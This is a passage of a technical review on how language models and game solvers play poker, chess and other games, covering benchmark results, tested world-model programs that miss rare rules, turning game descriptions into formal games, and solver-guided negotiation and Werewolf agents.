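GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-4o did about as well as folding every hand, so more than half of the improvement since GPT-4 came from reaching that level.

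The other results are more impressive. Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100 to this opponent, and several unassisted models now lose about as much or slightly less. *PokerSkill* describes unassisted models as performing "catastrophically", which doesn't fit its own table well. The four professionals who played Libratus in 2017 lost 14.7 bb/100, close to GPT-5.5's result. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different programs and no group of professionals has played in the benchmark. Provost and colleagues think the models are still below professional level, but measured by losses to a near-perfect opponent, the gap between the best models and good human players looks small.

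Much of the recent gain comes from letting models think for longer. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the programs that beat champions did some of their calculating during play, and Brown and Sandholm found that this made a very large difference in six-player poker. A reasoning model can also spend more time on a decision, by writing out a long chain of thought before it answers. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning, statistically no better than folding, and 17.8 bb/100 with reasoning at its highest setting.

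The benefit of longer thinking seems to level off. At its "high" setting, GPT-5.3 took about a minute and a half per hand and lost 18.2. At "extra high", it took more than five minutes, cost 3.6 times as much and lost 16.0, which is well within the margin of error. This is a single comparison on one model, but it is some evidence that longer thinking alone won't close the gap.

### What the models still get wrong

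Some of the remaining errors are surprisingly basic. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 misread its own cards, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. In one hand, it treated the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as a suited queen–nine. All the models that Provost and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake, and older models made worse ones. When the shared cards included three fives, GPT-4 wrote that the board showed five of a kind and that the hand would probably be a draw.

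Misreading explains only part of the loss. If two misreadings per hundred hands accounted for all 16 big blinds, each would have to cost 8, which is a lot for confusing a suited hand with an unsuited one. The rest must come from poor decisions about hands that the model read correctly.

Provost and colleagues divide poor decisions into two kinds. An *expected-value mistake* is taking an action that the equilibrium strategy never includes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is taking an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely.

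A player who takes an action too often or too rarely loses nothing against an opponent that doesn't react to the mistake. Suppose the pot holds 2 chips, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one may bet 2 more. At equilibrium, the opponent calls half the time. A bluff then wins 2 chips half the time and loses 2 the other half, so it averages zero, the same as giving up. A player who never bluffs therefore loses nothing. But an opponent who notices will fold to every bet, and the unbeatable hand will earn 2 chips instead of an average of 3.

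GTO Wizard AI plays the same strategy against every opponent, so the benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes, not patterns that an opponent could exploit. The models appear to have many such patterns. When GPT-5.3 faces an opening raise, it re-raises with only its best hands and calls with almost everything else, so an attentive opponent can infer from a re-raise what sort of hand it has. Provost and colleagues found that the models rarely mix their actions and seem to choose the best play for the cards they hold, without accounting for what else they might have held. Ordinary search has the same problem in games with hidden information.

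The scores in the table therefore overstate how well the models would do against a strong player who had studied them. Nobody has measured by how much, but Provost and colleagues want to add an opponent that adapts, which would test this directly. The fault may be easier to fix than it looks, since two of the late-2026 models in Foster's experiment used a random number generator without prompting and became hard to exploit.

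### PokerSkill

*PokerSkill* starts from the idea that models have already learned most of the relevant poker theory but apply the wrong part of it to a given hand. It therefore changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. Before each decision, ordinary code works out the facts that models tend to get wrong: which of 23 strength classes the hand belongs to, what the shared cards make possible, and which of about 60 betting patterns the hand has followed. The code then looks up the advice for that situation in a library written by expert players and adds only that advice to the prompt.

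The code also narrows the choice of actions through a budget. An experienced player knows roughly how much betting a hand can stand. A pair made with the highest shared card can usually bet in two rounds and call in all three, while a middling pair can call in only one or two. *PokerSkill* turns this into numbers. A hand h in context c starts with a budget B(h, c) for attacking and another for defending, and each earlier bet a<sub>t</sub> reduces what remains by a weight w that grows with the size of the bet relative to the pot:

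$$B_{\text{rem}} = B(h,c) - \sum_t w(a_t)$$

When the defence budget runs out, calling normally disappears from the options. The model chooses among whatever is left.

With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 20.4 to 8.0, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7.

The most informative test leaves out the language model. A script that used the same library and always took the first action on the list lost 13.2 bb/100, as much as GPT-5.5 on its own. GPT-5.5 with the library lost less than half as much. Its gain over the script is about 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence that the model's judgement adds something. The two Claude models' gains over the script are small enough to be luck.

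Taking the first action every time is also a crude way to use the library, because the list isn't ranked. A script that chose among the permitted actions at random, or by a simple rule based on pot size, would be a fairer test of what the model contributes. *PokerSkill* does not report such a test, and acknowledges that it has not separated the value of the expert rules from that of the model's judgement.

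#### Is it really solver-free?

*PokerSkill* describes its method as solver-free because no program searches the game or computes an equilibrium during play. However, the library draws on years of studying solvers. Its tables for the first round of betting cover 12 situations and list how often to raise, call or fold each hand. Solvers produce tables like these, and the experts wrote theirs from their knowledge of equilibrium play. The paper compares this with a professional who studies solver output at home and then plays without a computer.

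That comparison is fair when considering only what has to run during play. It is much weaker evidence that general AI can do without solvers, because people had to solve much of poker before anyone could write the library. *PokerSkill* is also a hybrid of a language model and an expert system, and its 60 betting patterns and 23 hand classes are the kind of game-specific engineering that its conclusion expresses hope of avoiding. Someone applying the method to a newly invented game would have no experts to consult.

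The same doubt applies, more weakly, to the models alone. As *PokerSkill* notes, their training text includes strategy books, forum discussions and solver output, so part of the climb from −136 to −13 may reflect better recall of published poker theory rather than better planning. *GENSTRAT* tested models on games that can't have been in their training data. A program generated 2,000 two-player card games with hidden information, and nine models played more than 36,000 matches in 50 of them. The newer models did better on average, so the improvement doesn't come only from having read about poker. But GPT-5 and Claude, two of the top three, could do well in one game and much worse in another that was strategically similar.

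### Scoring every decision

Total winnings don't show whether a model misjudged what its opponent held or judged it correctly and then acted badly. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) separate these errors in *Instrumenting Failure* by scoring every decision. They had three open models play Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and three other small games in which a program can compute an equilibrium. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate request that did not mention the action, estimated the probability of each thing its opponent might be hiding.

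To illustrate the scoring with Kuhn poker, suppose a player holds the 2 and the opponent opens with a bet. At equilibrium, the opponent bets three times as often with the 3 as with the 1, so the correct belief is 75% on the 3 and 25% on the 1. If the model answers 60% and 40%, its probability for the 1 is 15 percentage points too high, and its *belief error* is 0.15.

The second score measures whether the model's action fits its stated belief, even if that belief is wrong. If the model says it has a 60% chance of losing with 2 chips at stake, calling loses 0.4 chips on average and passing loses 1, so only calling fits that belief.

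The models did badly on both measures. Their average belief errors were between 0.25 and 0.29, while a player who never updated on the betting would have had an error of about 0.2. So when the models updated their beliefs based on their opponents' actions, they usually ended up further from the truth. Their actions fitted their stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random actions.

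Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy changes with the situation. In 10 of them, the model took the same action in every situation. This was partly because the models were set to always give their single most likely answer. With slightly more randomness in the output, the problem became much rarer, while the results on belief hardly changed.

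Kingston and colleagues tested models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, so their results are almost no evidence about GPT-5.5, and even less about GPT-6. The two requests also described the opponent differently, which could explain some of the mismatch. The method is more valuable than the results because, applied to a leading model, it could show whether the remaining losses come from poor inference, which more reasoning might fix, or from a failure to act on what the model has inferred. *Poker Arena* (2026) has a similar aim and scores seven leading models on nine aspects of their poker, such as how well they size their bets.

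### A small specialist that beat the large models

Liar's Poker, which Wall Street traders played in the 1980s, is less well documented than hold'em. In the reduced version that Dewey and colleagues used, each player receives three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may raise the bid once more. The players then count the digits. The bidder wins a unit from each opponent if the bid was true and pays each a unit if it wasn't.

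Dewey and colleagues used self-play to train a program called Solly for this game. Its neural network has two hidden layers of 256 units, tiny by current standards, and it doesn't search during play. In 1,000 hands against each model, it won 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Against experienced human players, it won 48 of 100 hands in the two-player game, but 100 hands are too few to show who was better.

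GPT-4.1 and o3 worked out how likely a bid was to be true and mostly assumed that nobody bluffs. GPT-4.1 never used the extra bid. Neither model looked for patterns in how Solly had played earlier hands, though a general model might be expected to do this better than a fixed program. Dewey and colleagues suspect that people who could adapt would easily beat these models in games with three or more players.

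GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later lost to Solly too. Most of the newer models improved when they could see the probabilities Solly would have used in their position, and some then beat it. Copying Solly would lead to a tie, so Dewey and colleagues conclude that the models' own reasoning added something. However, these matches were only 200 hands long, and the standard error would be around 7 units per 100 hands, so some of the wins may be luck. GPT-5.4 also used far fewer reasoning tokens (pieces of words) with Solly's advice, about 930 per decision instead of 4,050.

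A cheap specialised program made the best general models both stronger and cheaper to run, which counts against the view that such programs are becoming obsolete. But Solly trained on billions of hands, while the human experts had played perhaps 50,000 in their lives and the language models had probably had no practice at all, so losing narrowly to Solly doesn't reflect badly on them. Solly also plays only one small game, which somebody first had to program.

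### Chess and the Kaggle Game Arena

Chess is a harder test of calculation, and models alone are much further behind the specialists. The best-known comparison is the Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched in 2025. In its first chess competition, according to the chess news site Chessdom, the models received only text and had no tools or way to check that their moves were legal. Each pair played each other at least 40 times. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament held alongside the competition.

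By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Game Arena, well above the previous generation of Gemini models. They also led in the party game Werewolf, where they identified contradictions between players' statements and votes. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) credits the chess gains to strategic reasoning about ideas such as king safety, and contrasts this with engines that examine millions of positions a second. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which developed the top-ranked models and helps run the platform. Game Arena added two-player hold'em in February 2026.

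Such ratings show which models are better than others, but not how good any of them is. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 in April, the highest of 265 models on another chess leaderboard. That rating is on the leaderboard's own scale, so it can't be compared with a human rating. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), in which 17 models played one another at ten-seat tables, has the same limitation. GPT-5.2 came first there, but GPT-5.1 had placed seven positions below the older GPT-5, so a newer model isn't always a better player.

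Queen, a chess model from Princeton, has a grandmaster-level rating of 2697, but most of that strength comes from a chess engine's neural network. Queen attaches a small language model to a network from the engine Leela, and the language model puts the network's judgement into words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that without the network, the language model's rating drops to 514, and that it lost all 32 of its games. The network alone is rated 2987 and, by the usual rating formula, would score about 84% against Queen, so adding the language model provides explanations but makes the play considerably weaker. Results from a model with 4 billion parameters don't show what the largest ones can do, but they are a reason to check what a strong "language model" contains before attributing its strength to the language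 model itself.

### How far the trend can be extended

The extrapolation argument is that models went from hopeless to respectable at poker in under three years, so they should become superhuman soon. Some gains in other areas have been even faster. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely win this single-player card game a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for that model.

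These large gains in planning are serious evidence against the argument, made in 2024, that language models could not plan. But neither test has an opponent who looks for weaknesses. A plan that works in Slay the Spire keeps working no matter how often the player uses it, whereas a poker player with a fixed habit eventually meets someone who exploits it.

The poker trend is hard to extend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3, losses shrank by an average of 3.6 bb/100 a month. Progress has to slow down, because at that pace a model would have reached zero within five months, and zero is roughly where the scale ends. It may have slowed already, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.3's result by only 2.8 bb/100, which is less than the margin of error. Even a score of zero would not prove that a model had matched the solver, because the benchmark can't detect frequency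 mistakes.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) provides one of the few results for the newest models in a game with opponents, StarCraft. It tests them indirectly, by giving each model an hour to write a program that plays the game. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The models had far less time than the human programmers, and writing a program that plays a game is a different skill from playing it. Still, a model with a near-perfect score on puzzles evidently won't do as well in every contest.

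Cost may keep solvers in use even if general models catch up. The 5,000 hands that GPT-5.4 played in the benchmark cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to run. Pluribus needed about $144 of computing for its blueprint strategy, which it could then use for any number of hands. A solver is therefore much cheaper for a game that people play millions of times. But the expense of specifying a one-time negotiation as a game may outweigh any benefit from a solver, in which case a general model that plans reasonably well on its own would make more sense.

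## The sceptical view that stating the game correctly is the hard part

All four views so far assume that a person, a program or a model has a correct description of the game. A solver or planner works from the players, moves, payoffs and hidden information in its input, and it cannot detect errors in that input. A model working alone also relies on an understanding of the game that can be just as wrong. Sceptics conclude that in most real situations the hard part is working out what the game is, and that better planning does little to help with that.

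In rock-paper-scissors, one error in the rules can make a solver's strategy easy to beat. Suppose a program omits the rule that rock beats scissors, and scores that pair as a draw. Scissors then never loses. In this misstated game, every equilibrium strategy plays scissors at least half the time and never plays paper, and its exploitability under the program's rules is zero. But in the real game, an opponent who always plays rock would win at least half the rounds and lose none. More computing would not help, because the solver has already solved the misstated game exactly.

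Omissions are especially easy to overlook. Researchers who build programs to play any game from its written rules often state those rules in a Game Description Language. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) explains that anything a description in this language does not imply counts as false. The consequences of a missing rule therefore count as false rather than unknown, and nothing in the description marks the omission.

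People make such mistakes too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which formally defined one game with different payoffs from those the researchers' software had used.

### A program that passes its tests and loses

The main evidence for the sceptical view is *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, by Javier Aguilar Martín. Researchers usually accept a code world model once it reproduces a sample of recorded games between random players. Aguilar Martín asked whether a model that passes this test is good enough to plan with.

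The main experiment used the 5 × 5 chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players seldom get that far, and the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Planners, which protect their generals better, reached move 100 in 28% of games in one measurement and 43% in another.

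A program without the extra rule is otherwise correct. It passes the test if no sampled game triggers the rule, and it agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. But it scores the game as a draw at move 100, so the planner assigns no penalty to finishing a piece down.

Aguilar Martín had this planner play an opponent that used the true rules, with both running 600 simulations per move. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner had a win rate of 0.404 without the rule and 0.495 when both sides had the true rules. The difference of 0.091 has a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117, based on 4,800 games across the two conditions. The planner was wrong about less than 2% of positions, but those positions decided close games.

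For this comparison, Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty program by hand to differ from the true game in only one rule. A second experiment used programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from a rulebook with the rule left out. Nine of the 20 programs passed their tests, and all nine did worse than the fair baseline, by an average of 0.154. The larger loss probably comes from other small errors in the programs. With the full rulebook, all 20 programs passed and the win rate was 0.471, nearly even.

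None of the nine programs that passed had been tested on a game decided by the missing rule. The test rejected all ten programs whose samples included such a game. (One more program failed for an unrelated reason.) The risk of accepting a program with a missing rule therefore depends largely on how often the sample lacks such a game.

### The danger law

Let r be the probability that one random game triggers the missing rule, which Aguilar Martín calls its *rarity* (a lower figure means a rarer rule). One game fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. If the test uses N independent games, all of them fail to trigger it with probability (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>, and the faulty program passes. The *play cost* is how much the win rate then falls. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

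$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, the law gives:

| Sampled games | Chance of missing the rule | Expected fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |

Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini five recorded games. If a rule comes up in about one in 40 random games, it would take 119 games to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. For a rule that comes up once in a thousand random games, it would take about 3,000.

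The probability of missing the rule is exact, but the loss in play was measured for only one game and one kind of planner. Aguilar Martín also proves an upper limit on this loss. Suppose two planners have the same random seed, and one of them has a faulty program. They make identical moves until the search first queries the program on a case it gets wrong. The loss in play therefore can't exceed the probability that this happens during a game.

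The law leaves out one source of harm. A language model may see a rule in the examples and still fail to write it into the program.

It also doesn't show how common dangerous rules are. Such a rule has to be rare in random play and important in skilled play, and Aguilar Martín had to search for one. In Connect Four, the added rules that strongly affected skilled play also decided 12 to 38% of random games, so a 40-game test would almost certainly catch them. The 5 × 5 chess game was different because skilled games last much longer than random ones.

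Small games with complete rules showed no such problem. Aguilar Martín tested programs for three of them, including the 5 × 5 chess without the extra rule. Every program that passed was also correct, or very nearly correct, on the positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play.

The chess result therefore shows that a program can pass its tests and still lose, but it does not show that this usually happens. The same problem might explain why Lehrach and colleagues' backgammon program lost so heavily, but the experiments did not include backgammon.

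### Why more examples did not restore the rule

Showing the language model more games can't correct a missing rule if none of them triggers it, because a program with the rule and one without it give the same answer on every example. Any reason to prefer the correct program has to come from elsewhere, such as the rulebook.

Even examples that showed the rule made little difference. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini the incomplete rulebook and 54 moves from real games in which the extra rule decided the result. After 12 rounds of repair, both models' programs agreed with 95.9% of the test moves, but neither program contained the rule. When GPT-5.4 tried to fit 120 invented positions, it broke parts of its program that had been correct, which reduced accuracy to 0.4%.

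In a larger experiment, each repair round drew new games, up to about 1,400 in all. All 120 resulting programs lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut short and never showed the correct result. In 12 further runs, the messages showed that the correct result was a win for one side and that the program had returned a draw. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, although in nine of them the model had fixed nearly everything else. When the rulebook included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini wrote it correctly at the first attempt.

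Aguilar Martín calls this translation without inference, meaning that the models turn written rules into code but do not work out unwritten ones. Aguilar Martín only conjectures that this is true of language models in general, and I think the general claim goes too far. The models had a rulebook that contradicted the examples, and they may have followed the rulebook. In one run, Claude Sonnet considered the mismatches and decided that a draw at move 100 "already matched the specification". A human programmer might have done the same, or asked which source was right.

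None of these models' five attempts to write the 5 × 5 chess game from examples alone, without a rulebook, passed the test. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, worked out the unwritten rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Unlike the models in Aguilar Martín's study, it could also choose its own experiments.

The results still matter for hybrids because an error in a written description can survive much testing and repair if the model follows the description despite contrary evidence.

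### The Beacon game

Games with hidden information can go wrong in another way. The planner relies on an inference function to work out what it can't see, and a mistake there can ruin a plan even if the program has every move and payoff right. Aguilar Martín invented a two-player game called Beacon to demonstrate this:

1. Each player receives a secret type, 0 or 1.
2. The players take turns until each has made eight moves. Every move is a choice between two actions, one safe and one that loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's own type and how many moves that player has made. Players who know their type can therefore always survive, but their moves reveal it.
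3. Both players then guess the other's type. If only one guess is right, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

The faulty inference function is correct throughout the eight moves and then reverses its answer in the final round. A random player picks the safe action half the time, so a random game reaches the final round with probability (1/2)<sup>16</sup>, or 1 in 65,536. In a test of 2,000 random games, the function passed all 8,156 checks. A planner that used it lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct function. When both planners had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

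The danger law can be applied here without measurements. The error lowers the player's score by exactly 0.5 per game, the difference between always drawing and always losing, and the test misses the error 97% of the time, so the danger is the product of the two, 0.485. With only four moves each, 1 random game in 256 would reach the final round, and the same test would almost certainly find the error.

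Beacon shows only that this failure is possible. Aguilar Martín built both the game and the faulty function by hand, and no language model made this mistake. Poker seems much less vulnerable. In Kuhn poker, 80 random games are almost certain to visit every information set. In Leduc, players close to equilibrium would make only about 0.01% of their decisions in information sets that a test of 8,000 random games had missed. The situations that random players rarely reach are long exchanges of raises, which good players mostly avoid too. The risk is greater in games where skill means surviving long enough to reach a position that a careless player never sees.

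Language models did make a related mistake in a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the center square from both players. When the rulebook didn't mention the hidden square, a GPT-5.4 model wrote a program that handled every move correctly but gave players the right view of the board only 2% of the time. A test that checks only moves can't detect this error, but Lehrach and colleagues' tests also compare each player's view, so they would probably catch it.

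### Testing where the planner goes

If random games miss the positions that matter, one remedy is to test the program on positions that a skilled player would reach. Aguilar Martín tried this in Beacon by replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules. That game reached the final round and exposed four errors in 8,190 checks, so the test rejected the faulty function. A depth-first search also found the error, after only 17 positions. It needed no skilled player, but in most games the number of positions would grow too fast for such a search to finish.

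Aguilar Martín also derives a general guarantee. If a program is final before testing and then shows no errors on N new games, we can say with 95% confidence that its errors affect at most about 3/N of games of the same kind. For 2,000 random games the limit is 0.15%, which may reveal little about skilled play. If half of the 2,000 games came from a skilled player, the limit for that player's games would be about 0.3%.

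This is a good reply for games where someone already has a correct version to test against. A newly described game may have no such version, and if it does, the planner could often use that version directly. The repair experiments also showed that finding an error doesn't correct it.

Sometimes the real environment can take the place of a correct program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tries a plan in its own program, then takes the same actions in the real puzzle. After each action, software compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops the plan at the first difference. Every plan therefore tests the program in exactly the situations the planner reaches. *Tycho* (2026), another system for these puzzles, checks outcomes separately from movement, because a program may correctly predict how objects move but misidentify the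 goal or a hazard.

Such checks suit puzzles, where an agent can usually try again after a failed attempt. A company may not get another chance if it discovers halfway through a merger negotiation that it has misjudged the other side's aims.

### Turning plain descriptions into formal games

Aguilar Martín left the rules out on purpose, so the experiments do not measure how often language models misstate a game when they have a full description. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested this by giving 110 descriptions of five very small games to GPT-4o. Each game has two players with two choices each, and the five include the kind of game that Monica and Gary face. Most descriptions put the game into a new story, for example about politics or business.

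After seeing one worked example, GPT-4o wrote code that ran without errors in 98% of cases and described the game correctly in 88%. For the new stories, it was right 90% of the time when the text gave the payoffs as numbers and 83% when it did not. Most mistakes were wrong payoffs.

The same team's *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024) used automatic checks and found lower rates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each right about 77% of the time, and about two-thirds of the time when the descriptions gave no numerical payoffs. The hardest game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Without numbers, the models got it right only 30 to 34% of the time. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions named the winner without saying that the other player lost. Most readers would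 assume the loss, but a payoff table has to include it.

In games with several moves, stating the game correctly also means specifying what each player knows at each move. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, had GPT-4o build complete game trees for 18 games. The largest was Kuhn poker, whose tree has 30 endings. When GPT-4o had to build the whole tree in one step, it usually failed to group the positions a player can't tell apart. Even with error messages to help fix its code, it produced a correct tree for only 2 of the 11 imperfect-information games in five attempts at each.

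Deng and colleagues then had GPT-4o work out the information sets before building the tree. With this change, it got each of the 18 games right at least once in five attempts. It got only 11 or 12 games right all five times (the paper's tables differ), including only 4 of the 11 with imperfect information. Across those 11 games, 40 of the 55 attempts were correct, including two of the five at Kuhn poker. Deng and colleagues checked every tree by hand. A success rate of one in five is much less useful to someone who doesn't already know what the correct tree looks like.

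Board games have longer rulebooks but no hidden information. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to program 12 of them, with the games and pieces renamed so that the models could not simply recall existing code. Each model had one attempt per game in each of three formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 56% of its programs free of errors, compared with 39% across all three models.

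Most programs for checkers ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. In several games where players first place their pieces and later capture them, programs ended the game after the first move because the opponent had no pieces on the board yet. Becker and colleagues found these errors by playing the games and think some of their rule descriptions may have been unclear.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent results, such as Li and colleagues' game programs, are much better. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) goes beyond stating the rules to deciding which hands a solver should treat as similar. Experts have usually made that choice for poker, but here a language model makes it from a plain description of the game. In an original game that could not have been in any model's training data, its groupings beat a simple ranking of hands at every level of detail.

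The sceptical view is therefore becoming harder to defend for games that have a clear rulebook. The tests are weaker evidence about other situations, because the researchers mostly started with complete descriptions. Mensfelt and colleagues left five of their 100 new stories out of the accuracy figures because the text was incomplete or ambiguous. That was reasonable for measuring translation, but the sceptics are worried about unclear descriptions. In a trade dispute, for example, a model would have to decide who the players are, what each wants and which moves are open to them, and there would be no official answer to check its decisions against.

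## Whether conversation can be turned into moves a solver can handle

Every game solver needs a finite list of moves, which a conversation lacks even when the players and their aims are clear. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for CFR to record a regret for each. Cicero avoided the problem by planning over orders on a board and leaving only the wording to its language model. A debate or a salary negotiation has no board, and much of the strategy lies in what people say.

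Researchers have tried three ways to make conversation manageable for a solver. The solver can choose from a short list of instructions for the language model, or it can treat each group of similar statements as one move. Alternatively, the program can use statements only as evidence about hidden facts. All three approaches discard part of the conversation, and the discarded part may matter.

### A menu of instructions

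Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, had the solver choose an instruction and the language model write the message. In one of the Google DeepMind team's games, two players trade fruit. Each starts with a basket and a private value for each kind of fruit, and the instructions are tones: calm, assertive, submissive or "any". The game tree grows as follows:

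1. The player whose turn it is chooses a tone. This is the only move the solver controls.
2. The language model reads the conversation and the instruction and writes a message. Its output varies, so the tree treats the message as a chance event, like a deal of cards.
3. The other player sees the message but not the instruction behind it, and chooses a tone for the reply.
4. The conversation ends when the players strike a deal or reach the limit on messages. A language model then reads the exchange and gives each player a payoff.

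The result is an ordinary extensive-form game with hidden information, which a CFR solver can handle, but its tree grows quickly. If each player sends two messages and the program samples five texts for each of the four tones, every message multiplies the number of branches by 20, giving 160,000 endings. Gemp and colleagues list the computation needed to generate so much text among the method's main limitations.

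A smaller version shows how the solver's answer becomes a message. Suppose each trader sends one message, in an assertive or a submissive tone, and a completed trade creates four points of value. After many sampled conversations, the average payoffs to the first and second trader might be:

| | Second trader assertive | Second trader submissive |
|---|---|---|
| First trader assertive | 0, 0 (no deal) | 3, 1 |
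| First trader submissive | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the second trader is assertive with probability q, the first trader averages 3(1 − q) by being assertive and q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q, by being submissive. These averages are equal when q = 1/2. The same calculation applies to the second trader, so both traders using each tone half the time is an equilibrium, and each averages 1.5 points. The program then draws a tone at random. If it draws "submissive", it adds that instruction to the prompt, and the language model might write, "I'd be happy with whatever you think is fair for two of my apples."

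### When the solver finds more than one answer

In that equilibrium, a quarter of the conversations end without a deal. The table has two other equilibria, in which one trader is always assertive and the other always submissive. Every conversation in these ends in a deal, but as with Monica and Gary, the two players' solvers may each return a different one. CFR doesn't settle which equilibrium to choose. If it starts from an even split, neither tone accumulates regret, so CFR stays there. If one trader starts out slightly more assertive, CFR moves to the equilibrium that favors that trader.

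A longer conversation helps, because a trader who has read an assertive opening can back down, but this gives the advantage to whoever writes first. Another option is to replace equilibrium with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In this table, that outcome is for both traders to be submissive (2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1). But it isn't stable unless the traders can commit to it, since either one would gain a point by turning assertive. Gemp and colleagues also ran their method with the Nash bargaining solution.

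### Gains over an unguided model

Gemp and colleagues also tested the method in two other games. In one, players with private preferences try to agree on a day for a meeting, and the instructions are days to propose. In the other, players debate a topic by appealing to logic (logos), the speaker's character (ethos) or emotion (pathos), and a language model scores each side 0 or 1. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the messages. The table gives averages over 200 generated games.

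| Game | Gain from switching to CFR's instructions | Gain still available from abandoning them |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column shows how much a player gains by following the solver against an unguided opponent. In the debates, that player wins roughly one more debate in ten. The second column shows how much players could still gain by deviating when both follow the solver. This gain is smaller than the first in every game, so the instructions are fairly stable.

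These gains were measured in a game that the language model itself defined. It wrote the messages and judged the outcomes, the tests covered only deviations to other items on the menu, and no people took part. The assigned style also wasn't always recognizable in the messages. When a separate model read the debate messages and guessed which of the three styles the writer had been told to use, it was right 75 times out of 100.

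Using a language model as the judge is risky because a solver selects whatever scores well, including moves that the judge scores too highly by mistake. Gemp and colleagues checked the judge on thousands of short exchanges with known payoffs, and the larger version of PaLM 2 was often off by less than 10% of the possible range. But real haggling is messier than those exchanges, which followed a template that stated the terms outright.

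For trades and meetings, a better solution is to have the language model extract the agreed terms, which ordinary code can then use to add up what the deal is worth to each side. This would not work for debates, where the judge's opinion is the outcome.

The choice of menu limits the method more severely. In the fruit game, the solver picks the tone, but the language model decides how many apples to ask for, so most of the negotiation is outside the solver's control. The menu might also leave out the strongest move, such as mentioning a rival buyer.

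To extend the menu, Gemp and colleagues used *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). This method finds an equilibrium for the current menu, generates new instructions at random, tests them against that equilibrium, adds the best one and repeats. In the fruit game, it started with an equilibrium that favored "submissive" and added only more tones ("angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic"). PSRO can find the rival buyer only if the random generator produces it.

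Solving every new conversation would be slow, so the team also trained a small neural network to predict CFR's choices from the text. The network helped with choosing a tone in new fruit trades, where a player at equilibrium would choose its guidance over none about 76% of the time. It did not help with choosing a day in new scheduling games, where the figure was only 44%.

### Learned categories in Werewolf

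A program can derive the menu from what players say, so that nobody has to write it. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves and know each other. The Village side has a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, a Doctor, who can protect one player each night, and three Villagers. The Werewolves eliminate a player every night, and every day the survivors talk and vote someone out.

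The training repeats five steps:

1. **Play.** A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays all the roles. Whenever a player speaks, the model drafts several strategically different statements and uses one at random.
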